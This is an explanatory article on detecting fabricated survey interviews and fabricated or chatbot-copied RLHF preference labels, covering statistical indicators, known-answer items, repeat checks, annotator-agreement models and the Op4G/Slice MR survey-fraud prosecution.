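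### Which indicators mattered, and how much three cases prove

Schwanhäuser and colleagues compared the indicators using discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates known falsifiers from everyone else. The length of the individual interviews had the largest weight (−12.0), followed by length relative to the number of questions asked (+10.6). The researchers conclude that time is crucial, but these two indicators are so closely related that their weights mostly cancel, and the size of either weight is weak evidence of how much that indicator matters.

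Each indicator's own correlation with the combined score gives a steadier comparison. The share of middle answers on seven-point scales had the strongest correlation, at 0.37. Middle answers on longer scales and a lack of variation within blocks of similar questions both reached 0.33, and the interviewer's favorable ratings reached 0.27. Interview length came sixth at 0.21, which suggests that bland answers were at least as good a sign of falsification in this survey as haste. Filter questions, which had the third-largest weight, came 27th.

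All 21 indicators from the individual interviews pointed in the predicted direction, but only six of the 11 from the household interviews did. The household questionnaire was shorter, so there were fewer answers in which patterns could appear. An interviewer may also have known the household's size and type of accommodation without asking, which would make the invented answers partly true.

The evidence for the whole approach is weaker than the perfect detection rate suggests, because that rate comes from only three falsifiers. A method that catches only half of all falsifiers would still catch all three one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval is 29% to 100% for the detection rate and 0.3% to 7.4% for the false-positive rate. The evidence for the ranking of indicators is weaker still. The best combination accounted for 57% of the variation between falsifiers and other interviewers,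 but with 32 indicators and 98 interviewers, random numbers would account for about 33%.

There is also some circularity, because investigators used statistical methods, alongside recontacts and questioning, to find F2 and F3. It isn't surprising that statistical methods can find them again. A falsifier whose data looked ordinary might never have been investigated, and the study would then count that person as honest.

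### Learning from known falsifiers

A meta-indicator relies on assumptions about fraud and doesn't need examples of it. Researchers can instead train an algorithm on interviews that investigators have already classified as real or invented. In the third study of the dissertation, Schwanhäuser tried regression models, decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks on the refugee survey and on data from an experiment on how people falsify interviews.

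When the training and test interviews came from the same survey, the algorithms worked well, and those based on decision trees worked best. But splitting the interviews at random makes this test too easy, because the same falsifier's interviews can end up in both the training and test sets, and the algorithm can learn that person's habits. Schwanhäuser therefore ran a second version that kept all of each interviewer's work in one set, and the tree-based algorithms still did well.

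The third version trained the algorithms on the experiment and tested them on the refugee survey. The algorithms found some falsifications but misclassified most of the interviews, and using them to choose which interviewers to check would have been no better than choosing at random. The two datasets differed in their questions and respondents, and the experimental falsifiers weren't trying to keep a real job, but it isn't clear which of these differences caused the poor results. The failure is a strong reason for a survey organization with no confirmed cases of its own not to rely on cases from another organization.

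### When do two interviews match too closely?

Checks for bland or hasty answers can miss a falsifier who copies a real interview, because the copied answers vary as much as a real person's. A computer can easily find exact copies. Copies with a few changes are harder to find, and researchers disagree about how close a match has to be to count as suspicious.

In *Don't Get Duped* (2016), Kuriakose and Robbins paired each respondent with the one whose answers were most similar and recorded the share of questions on which the two agreed. They argued that shares above 85% are rare in honest data and probably indicate fabrication. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center replied the same year, in *Evaluating a new proposal for detecting data falsification in surveys*, that honest surveys can exceed this threshold, because the share depends on the number of questions, the number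 of possible answers, the number of respondents and how alike those respondents are.

Simple probability supports Pew's objection. If 1,000 honest people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and opinion on each question is evenly and independently divided, the chance that even one of the 499,500 pairs of respondents agrees on more than 85 questions is practically zero. With only 20 questions, about 100 pairs will agree on more than 85% of them. With 100 questions but 82% of people giving the same answer to each, about 114 pairs will pass the threshold without any copying. With 100 respondents instead of 1,000, either of these last two surveys would produce only about one such pair.

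Real opinions aren't independent, which makes high matches more common. People who go to church every week will probably give similar answers to a dozen other questions about religion, so a survey of a devout town could contain many near-duplicates.

Near-duplicates are still useful evidence, but 85% can't serve as a universal limit, so an analyst has to work out how much matching to expect from a particular questionnaire and population. Copying becomes more plausible if the close matches all belong to one interviewer, whereas people from the same town who match equally well whoever interviewed them are probably just similar. For a German panel study on the labor market, Schwanhäuser compared the share of matching answers within each interviewer's workload with the share across all interviews, which helps to distinguish these two cases.

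### Fraud above the interviewer

Duplicate analysis can also expose supervisors and office staff who pad a dataset with copied records. Tests that score individual interviewers are poorly suited to catching this, because a supervisor can spread the copies across several interviewers' names. Interviewers can also work together, so Schwanhäuser and colleagues chose not to correct for differences between regions. Such a correction could hide a group of falsifiers in one area.

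Any test that compares workers, including annotators, with their colleagues becomes weaker as more of them cheat, because the falsifiers' own scores raise the average and widen the spread. If a fraction *f* of the staff falsify, their average score can be at most √((1 − *f*)/*f*) standard deviations above the overall average. For three falsifiers among 98 interviewers, the limit is 5.6. For one in five, it is exactly 2, so a cutoff of 2 will miss at least some of them. If nine in ten falsify, the limit is 0.33, and the honest minority may look like the outliers.

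Fraud was routine at two American market research firms, Op4G and Slice MR, which kept panels of people who could take surveys for a small payment and sold the results to clients. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, announced charges against eight people over invented survey data (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*).

One of them, Ryan Stoudt, had been a sales executive at Op4G and then chief revenue officer at Slice. In his *Plea Agreement* (2025) in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, he accepted that, starting around 2014, senior staff recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different members of the public. They called these people "ants" and paid them for each survey. A 2020 email describes a survey that sought 10,000 responses from adults with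 psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who were on biologic medication. Between 2014 and early 2025, the firms billed more than $10 million for work that included such data, and over the last six years the data helped generate about 90% of their revenue.

Some clients threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or submitted repeatedly from one internet address, and used screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. The conspirators shared instructions for getting past these checks, and sometimes mixed invented responses with real ones. The checks depended on the seller's staff not helping the cheats, but here the staff were organizing the cheating. Recontacting respondents would also have been difficult, because the firms ran the panels the respondents supposedly came from.

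An executive who joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022 discovered the fraud about six months later and became a whistleblower, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). By then it had been running for about eight years. Investigators allege that it had at least 64 victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities, the New Hampshire radio station WZID reported in *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*.

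Four of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Frank Hayden and Daniel Harriman pleaded guilty in February 2026 and Stoudt in March, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire. WZID reported that Frank Nappo has also pleaded guilty. The judge scheduled sentencing for the first three in May and June 2026, but Retraction Watch mentioned no sentences in its August report. The other four defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

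The clients still have to decide what to do with the data. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a federally funded study of mindfulness and was about to publish. An FBI agent told him that some of the firm's data were real, but that nobody could determine how much of his own was fake. Victorson's team discarded all its data and collected new data. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held. Another group had published a study of social media and young adults with cancer. It couldn't establish whether its data were fraudulent either, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

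## Applying survey tests to preference labels

An invented interview contains dozens or hundreds of made-up answers, while an invented preference label contains a single choice between two options. Survey tests can still be useful, because one annotator may submit thousands of labels. But a lab that borrows these tests also borrows an argument about how people cheat:

1. Annotators who fabricate labels do so to save effort.
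2. Saving effort leaves patterns in the labels, or in how the annotator produced them.
3. Honest annotators don't produce the same patterns.
4. Fabricators don't know which patterns the lab is looking for.

If all four premises hold, the lab can find fabricators by measuring the patterns. Each premise can fail, and some fail more easily for labels than for interviews.

Whether fabricators save effort, and what kind, depends on how they are paid. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a human evaluation in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earned $0.01 per comparison. If a prompt and two answers came to 550 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would earn about 27 cents an hour, while someone who clicked every five seconds would earn $7.20. An annotator paid by the hour has no reason to finish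 early and may fabricate labels at an ordinary pace. Someone who wants to damage the model may also be willing to work hard.

Random clicks are hard to detect by looking for patterns because they leave hardly any. A survey falsifier who invents a respondent's age, job and opinions has many chances to be too bland or to contradict himself. Random clicks split evenly between left and right and between longer and shorter answers, as honest choices might. They are unrelated to the content of the answers, but a lab can see this only if it already knows something about what an honest annotator would choose. Repeated comparisons and known-answer items provide that knowledge, so they matter more for preference labels than the indicators that survey researchers compute from ordinary survey answers.

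Checks are also hard to keep secret. The people who faked surveys for Op4G and Slice MR shared instructions for getting past their clients' checks, and annotators can do the same. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend between a few tens and a hundred known-answer items in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, partly because a small set is easier to attack. An annotator who learns that the lab measures response time can wait before clicking, but learning that it uses known-answer items helps much less if the annotator can't tell which items they are.

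The remaining premise, about honest annotators, is the weakest of the four because nearly every pattern that fabrication might leave also has an innocent explanation.

### Indicators borrowed from surveys

| Survey indicator | Equivalent for comparisons | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short interviews | Little time for the amount of text | One answer is plainly wrong, or the annotator reads fast |
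| First or last option on a list | Left or right answer chosen too often | A stronger model wrote most of the answers on that side |
| Middle answers on rating scales | Many "slightly better" or "about the same" choices | The answers really are close |
| Little variation within a block | Long runs on one side, or regular alternation | Hardly any, if the lab randomizes the sides |
| Little text in open questions | The same explanation for many comparisons | The same reason often applies |
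| None | Longer answer chosen almost every time | Longer answers are often more helpful |
| Benford's law, rounding | None | |
| Filter questions | Usually none | |

The evidence for these adapted tests comes from surveys and ordinary annotators, not from preference labels that an investigation has confirmed as fabricated.

Tests based on Benford's law and rounding don't carry over to preference labels because they need numbers that people supply freely, such as incomes. A label is one of two options, or at most a point on a short scale. Most comparison forms also lack filter questions, although a form can create a similar effect by accident. If it asks for a written reason only after a strong preference, annotators who want to save effort will report weak preferences.

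**Time.** Honest annotators also decide quickly when a choice is easy, so a very fast label isn't necessarily fabricated. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites research in which faster decisions tended to indicate clearer preferences. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) add in *ResponseRank* that response times also depend on the annotator's usual speed and the complexity of the task, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as the labels of one annotator. With this comparison, annotators aren't suspected merely for reading faster than their colleagues.

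A better sign of fabrication would be labeling time that doesn't vary with the length of the answers. Someone who reads the answers should take longer on average over 1,000 words than over 100, whereas someone who clicks without reading may take eight seconds over both. A lab could measure this as the correlation between time and text length for each annotator.

Treating speed purely as a sign of confidence is also risky. Kaufmann and colleagues train a reward model to expect larger score differences where an annotator decided faster. With simulated response times, this method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match standard training. But if a real annotator judged some comparisons and clicked through others, the fabricated labels would probably be the fastest, and the method would treat them as that person's strongest preferences.

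A lab may not have the data to run these tests. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the annotator. Computing indicators per annotator requires at least a stable pseudonym for each person.

**Side.** A preference for the left or right answer is easy to measure but can easily be misread. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that the vendor Scale AI labeled for Nvidia, in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that annotators may have favored the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also came out ahead, by 39.3% to 33.9%, when annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness. This fits the explanation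 about stronger models, although annotators could see both responses when they gave those ratings.

Excluding tasks without a winner, the second response won 53.3% of the time. If an honest annotator chose the second response at that rate over 1,000 labels, the total would be 2.1 standard deviations from an even split. A test that flagged everyone more than two standard deviations from 50% would flag about half of the honest annotators. The lab can avoid this by randomizing which side each response appears on and comparing annotators with each other instead of with 50%.

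In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor with 40,476 samples, the average preference was −0.003, almost exactly neutral. But a neutral average doesn't show that each annotator's labels are sound, because one annotator who always clicked left and another who always clicked right would also average out to neutral.

**Length.** The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias toward longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Honest annotators have this bias too, so only an extreme bias suggests fabrication. If an honest annotator chooses the longer answer 60% of the time, the chance of choosing it in 20 out of 20 independent comparisons is about 1 in 27,000. An annotator who automatically picks the longer answer only when tired would be much harder to notice.

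Checking annotators against each other may not help. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide from a seller of labeling tools, warns that annotators who all choose answers by length or confident tone will agree with each other without judging quality. A more direct test is to include comparisons in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

In surveys, too many middle answers were among the better signs of falsification, but in comparisons they are common even without falsification. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 judgments after filtering, and 148 of them were ties. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators mark two valid answers as tied, to make them look harder for differences. This also removed the easiest middle answer to give.

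Long runs of choices on the same side are stronger evidence. If the lab randomizes which answer appears on the left, an honest annotator has an even chance of choosing left each time, regardless of the answers' content. A run of 20 would occur in about one in 1,000 batches of 1,000 labels.

**Explanations.** Some projects, including HelpSteer2-Preference, ask annotators to write down why they chose an answer. Someone saving effort may paste the same sentence every time, but an honest annotator can also have good reason to write "Response 2 is more detailed" hundreds of times. An explanation that mentions something neither answer contains is a stronger warning sign. Varied explanations are now weak evidence of honest work, since chatbots can write a new and plausible reason for every comparison.

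A vendor could combine these indicators into one score, as Schwanhäuser and colleagues did for interviewers. The vendor would first need to test the score on confirmed cases, because the signs that exposed three German interviewers may not have the same weight in preference labeling.

### Asking the same question twice

A lab can also show an annotator the same comparison again with the two answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in several languages, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used 15 pairs and their reversals to calculate how much order affected each annotator.

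Someone who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent if a repeated pair appears in the same order, but will contradict every earlier choice if the order is reversed. The table shows what to expect from four kinds of annotator if the lab randomizes which side each answer appears on. Its last column covers circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| What the annotator does | Left answer chosen | Same answer chosen after reversal | Circular sets of three |
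|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | About 50% | Usually | Few, if the answers differ clearly |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer answer | About 50% | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the longer answer therefore scores better than judging honestly in the last two columns. Very high consistency is not evidence of care, and on difficult comparisons it might be a reason to look closer.

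The number of repeats the lab needs depends on how consistent honest annotators are. If they repeat their choice 90% of the time, 18 repeats are enough to catch 95% of random clickers while flagging no more than 1% of honest annotators. If they repeat it only 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the lab needs about 110. The repeats in that study came three days later, whereas repeats within one session partly measure whether annotators remember their first choice.

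Rewording the prompt makes a repeat harder to recognize, but it can also change how honest people judge it. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 16.7% of ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. They also found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic, psychological and behavioral traits explained little of it. A lab therefore can't easily predict how consistent a particular honest annotator should be.

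Circular preferences are rarer than contradictions. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) studied judgments of search results and combined the choices of several workers. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of the sets of three documents had no circular preferences. An earlier study it cites found 99% for individual judges. Three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so a worker clicking at random would avoid circular preferences 75% of the time.

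When workers could declare a tie, the share of consistent sets fell to 75%, the same as for random clicking without ties. The test is therefore only useful when annotators can't declare a tie. If honest annotators produce circles 1% of the time, a lab would need 23 sets of three, or 69 comparisons, to catch 95% of random clickers with no more than 1% false positives. But if the three answers were equally good, an honest annotator would produce almost as many circles as a random clicker.

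Labs also seldom have suitable data. Most prompts come with only two answers, and a circle requires at least three. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers at once, but even a careless ranking can't contain a circle.

### Known-answer items

A known-answer item is a comparison for which the lab already knows which response is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues say the right answer must be clear, because honest annotators would disagree on a close comparison. They also say the item must look like the rest of the work, or annotators will be careful only on the test items.

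The researchers choose the items with a reward model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one answer. The lab keeps the comparisons where this probability is furthest from 50%, and the researchers suggest that experts then remove any unsuitable items. In most of the six preference datasets, the model's most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time.

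That last step matters because a reward model may be confident for the wrong reason. If it has learned to favor long answers, it will select items that an annotator can pass by picking the longer answer. Experts should make sure that the shorter answer wins a fair share of items.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested known-answer items on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were tests. The test items looked normal for half of the participants, while for the other half the prompt included an instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received £1, plus another £0.50 if they got both test items right.

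| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap was 11.1 points for normal-looking items and 7.0 for instructed ones, which the researchers take as evidence that normal-looking items work better. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. With 45 people and 315 scored labels in each condition, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two gaps by at least five points, which is more than the 4.1 observed.

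The 81.1% figure also shows that failing such a short test is weak evidence of random clicking. If the people who failed were a mixture of random clickers and people who were right 92.2% of the time, only about a quarter of them would have been clicking at random. A random clicker would also have a 25% chance of passing both items.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose honest annotators match 70% of the known answers and random clickers match 50%. The lab wants to catch 95% of the clickers while flagging only 1% of the honest annotators. The number of items it needs is approximately

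$$n = \left(\frac{z_1\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + z_2\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)}}{p_h - p_f}\right)^2$$

where *p*<sub>h</sub> and *p*<sub>f</sub> are the match rates of honest annotators and fabricators. The values *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the lab will accept. They are 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 1.64 for missing 5% of fabricators. The result is 89, or about 90 items. Out of 90, an honest annotator would match 63 on average and a random clicker 45, and the lab would flag anyone with 52 or fewer.

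| Honest match rate | Fabricator's match rate | False-positive rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1% | About 90 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.01% | About 160 |
| 92% | 50% | 1% | 16 |
| 70% | 66% | 1% | About 2,100 |

The test can be much shorter if its items are clear. If honest annotators match 92% of them, about the rate among people who passed the normal-looking tests on Prolific, 16 items are enough.

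The last row of the table describes someone who judges four out of five comparisons honestly and clicks through the rest. This person matches 66% of the known answers, and separating 66% from 70% takes more than 20 times as many items as separating 50% from 70%. A lab can therefore use known-answer items to reliably find people who fabricate nearly everything, but it can't afford enough items to find those who fabricate occasionally.

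The test also takes time. If one comparison in 20 is a known-answer item, an annotator has to complete 1,800 comparisons before the lab has results for 90. By then the lab may have trained on many of the labels. Putting the known-answer items first would give earlier results, but it would miss anyone who started carefully and gave up later, as two of the German interviewers did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends periodic audits for labels that drift, and these would suit this problem too.

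### Why a flag should start an inquiry

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 annotators, 20 of whom click at random, and gives each of them the 90-item test. The test will flag about 19 of the 20 random clickers and about 10 of the 980 honest annotators, so roughly a third of the people it flags will be honest. If only two annotators were clicking at random, the test would probably flag both, along with about 10 honest annotators.

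With 160 items and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the vendor would still catch 19 fabricators and would usually flag nobody else. But this calculation assumes that every honest annotator has the same 70% chance of matching each known answer, which is unlikely because comparisons differ in difficulty. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some comparisons were so ambiguous that even trained annotators struggled to choose confidently. A careful annotator whose specialty consists of hard cases might match only 60% of the known answers, and the 90-item test would flag that person 37% of the time.

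Even modest differences between honest annotators increase false flags. If their true match rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of five points, the 90-item test flags about 45 honest people instead of 10, and the 160-item test flags about 14 instead of practically none. Adding items reduces the effect of chance, but not the real differences between honest people. The vendor can reduce those by giving everyone the same mix of known-answer items, or by comparing specialists only with others in their field.

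A flag is still useful evidence. In the simple case, where all honest annotators match 70%, a fabricator is 95 times as likely as an honest annotator to be flagged, so a flag raises the probability that an annotator is fabricating from 2% (odds of 20 to 980) to 66%. If the vendor then finds a second, independent sign that is five times as common among fabricators as among honest annotators, such as timing that never varies with the length of the text, the probability rises to 91%.

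This works only if the second sign is independent of the first. An annotator who failed because the lab's answers were wrong in one subject would fail again on another 90 items in that subject. So the inquiry should begin by checking whether the recorded answers to the missed items are right. Reversed repeats and timing can then provide a different kind of evidence, and the annotator can explain a few recent choices.

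How much evidence the vendor needs also depends on what it plans to do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Excluding a label on suspicion wastes the money spent on it and may bias the data if the excluded people had distinctive tastes. Dismissing someone requires stronger evidence because an honest person could lose their job.

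### Checking annotators against experts or themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of monitoring annotators without known answers. In the model, an annotator considers a share η of the comparisons properly and picks at random on the rest. The paper compares two ways for the lab to estimate η.

In the first, an expert labels some of the same comparisons. The probability that the annotator and the expert agree is

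$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *p* and *p*<sub>e</sub> are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first answer. If both are 80% on every comparison, *c̄* is 0.36, and a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time. If either is 50%, *c̄* is zero and the expert's label reveals nothing about effort.

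The researchers calculated the smallest possible error for any such test on four public datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where many comparisons are close, reducing the error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. Skywork's comparisons are clearer and required far fewer. These are best-case figures because the researchers assumed the test could use the true preference probabilities, which no expert knows. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the lab would have to pay experts to check a few hundred of them every week, and the researchers point out that it might as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

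The other method is self-consistency monitoring, in which the annotator labels some comparisons twice. The probability that the two labels match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + (1 - \delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where δ measures how unstable a careful annotator's choices are. A careful annotator gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2. This avoids the expert's cost, and it doesn't penalize annotators for having unusual preferences. It is the more informative check whenever 1 − δ is greater than *c̄*.

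Whether that holds depends on how consistently honest annotators repeat their choices. For their main analysis of pay, Liu, Wang and colleagues set δ at 0.02, so a fully attentive annotator repeats 99% of choices. They also tried values up to 0.20, which implies a repeat rate of 90%, close to what *PARIKSHA* measured. The 68% rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean a δ of 0.64 if those participants were fully attentive. In that case, 1 − δ would be 0.36, and asking the annotator again would be no more informative than asking the expert in the example above.

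Liu, Wang and colleagues also model two ways to base pay on the results. One contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, such as 90 matches in 100 repeats. The other is linear, with pay rising in proportion to the share of matches. They measure how far each contract falls short of an ideal in which the lab could see the annotator's effort directly. With *n* checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the bonus and 1/*n* for linear pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and 25% under linear pay.

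The bonus does worse because annotators can reduce their effort as the test becomes more accurate, until they are only just safely above the threshold. Luck therefore still affects who gets paid, and annotators who dislike risk want compensation for it. If annotators cared only about their average pay, linear pay would have no shortfall.

These results come from proofs and simulations and are sensitive to δ. Using the model's formulas and the effort level from its main simulation, if δ rose from 0.02 to 0.64, linear pay would need about 45 times as many repeats to work equally well.

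A more serious problem is the assumption that annotators who stop paying attention choose at random. Paying for consistency gives them a reason to follow a fixed rule instead. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match every repeat and earn the maximum without reading anything. If the repeats keep the answers in the same order, someone who always clicks left will also earn the maximum. A lab that pays for consistency therefore needs to reverse the answer order in repeats and include known-answer items on which these easy rules give the wrong answer.

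## Annotators who copy from a language model or from each other

An annotator who copies a chatbot's choices can pass both known-answer items and reversed repeats, because a capable model usually gets clear comparisons right whichever answer comes first. To find such annotators, the lab has to look at how annotators agree with each other. This requires several annotators to label at least some of the same comparisons, but it doesn't require an answer key.

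### Scoring annotators without an answer key

The simplest score is how often an annotator agrees with colleagues, but it counts agreement with a careless colleague as much as agreement with a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with a similar problem in medical records, where the recorded answers contain errors and the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Their algorithm estimates the right answers and each person's error rate together. In this small example, four annotators have labeled the same five comparisons:

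| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 75% |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | 0% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | 75% |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | 25% |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 50% |

1. Take the share of votes for A as the probability that A is the right answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average probability of the answers that person chose. For Ana this is (0.75 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/5, or 75%. Ben also gets 75%, Cam 65% and Dee 55%.
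3. Recalculate the probabilities, giving accurate annotators more weight. A vote from someone with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 3 for Ana and Ben, 1.86 for Cam and 1.22 for Dee. On comparison 5, the odds for A become (3 × 3)/(1.86 × 1.22), or about 4 to 1, so the tie turns into an 80% probability for A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

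After one more round, the probability of A on comparison 5 is 98%. The algorithm's final accuracy estimates are 100% for Ana and Ben, 60% for Cam and 40% for Dee. A vote from an annotator whose accuracy is below 50% counts as evidence for the other response, so Dee's vote for B becomes weak evidence for A. The algorithm can therefore learn even from an annotator who reverses every choice in protest.

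For simplicity, the example assumes that A and B are equally likely and that each annotator has a single accuracy rate. The full method estimates how common each answer is and how often each annotator errs for each true answer. These separate error rates expose an annotator who chooses A too often. In preference data, the "right" answer is only the one the group tends to favor.

Correlated agreement takes a different approach. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, developed it from an earlier method for questions with two possible answers. With two options, the score for a pair of annotators is

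$$\text{score} = P(\text{match on the same comparison}) - P(\text{match on different comparisons})$$

The subtraction removes the agreement that people would reach without looking at the content. Suppose a stronger model wrote most of the answers on the left, so that honest annotators choose left 80% of the time. Someone who always clicks left will match them on 80% of comparisons, but will also match them 80% of the time when the lab pairs labels from different comparisons, so the score is zero.

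In the small table, Ana and Ben match on all five comparisons. Of the 20 ways to pair one of Ana's labels with Ben's label on a different comparison, eight match, so their score is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. Averaging each annotator's scores with all colleagues gives 0.23 each for Ana and Ben, 0.07 for Cam and −0.13 for Dee, the same order as before.

With more than two options, the method first has to work out which labels count as agreeing. For each pair of options *i* and *j*, it computes

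$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i \text{ and } j \text{ on the same item}) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

and counts the two as agreeing if Δ is positive. On a five-point scale, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" will probably count as agreement, because they occur together more often than chance would produce. Shnayder and colleagues proved that if annotators have no information except their own judgments of the items, no strategy pays better on average than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the content pays less.

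### Why copying looks like reliability

If Ana and Ben had both taken their labels from the same chatbot, while Cam and Dee had read every answer, the table would be the same. Dawid-Skene would still give Ana and Ben perfect accuracy, and correlated agreement would still rank them first.

Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the right answer. Under that assumption, two people who keep agreeing must both be finding the right answer, since they would rarely make the same mistakes by chance. A shared chatbot breaks the assumption because everyone who copies it also copies its mistakes. Correlated agreement has the same weakness. It rewards annotators whose labels match more often on the same comparison than on different ones, and copied labels do so because they depend on the content of each comparison.

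For example, suppose honest annotators agree 65% of the time both with each other and with a chatbot, while two people copying that chatbot agree 95% of the time. If 20% of an annotator's colleagues are copying, an honest annotator will agree with colleagues 65% of the time on average, and a copier 71%. In this example, honest annotators never have a higher average agreement rate than copiers, however few people copy.

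Shnayder and colleagues acknowledged the problem years before ChatGPT. They cited a warning that people who coordinate on an unintended source of information may earn more than those who report honestly, and a suggestion to check a random share of reports against the truth.

### How many workers use language models

Crowd workers were using chatbots for paid writing within months of ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract in June 2023. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT and summaries ChatGPT had written. It flagged 15 or 21 of the 46 new summaries, depending on the cutoff, so they estimated that 33% to 46% involved a language model.

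The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran the same task on Prolific with 168 workers and estimated that about a third used a model. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they also tested ways to discourage this with 720 workers. When they told workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, the estimated rate fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries that their classifier attributed to models were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the key terms, so a reviewer who looked only at quality would have preferred them.

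The newest figures differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted using AI. This flagged four of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 92% for Mechanical Turk. The researchers had no independent proof of who had used a model.

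All three studies used writing tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing. A preference label takes one click, and copying a prompt and two answers into a chatbot is more work than clicking at random. Annotators could therefore use chatbots less often for comparisons, except where the lab also asks for a written explanation.

Annotators who use a language model to write an explanation may still choose the label themselves. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67.4% of suspected model users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. All three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the choices.

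Speed is a poor guide to model use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators were no faster with a model's suggestions. They took 66 to 91 seconds per text on the main dataset, compared with 54 without suggestions, though with suggestions they also had an extra question to answer.

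### Measuring what annotators add beyond the model

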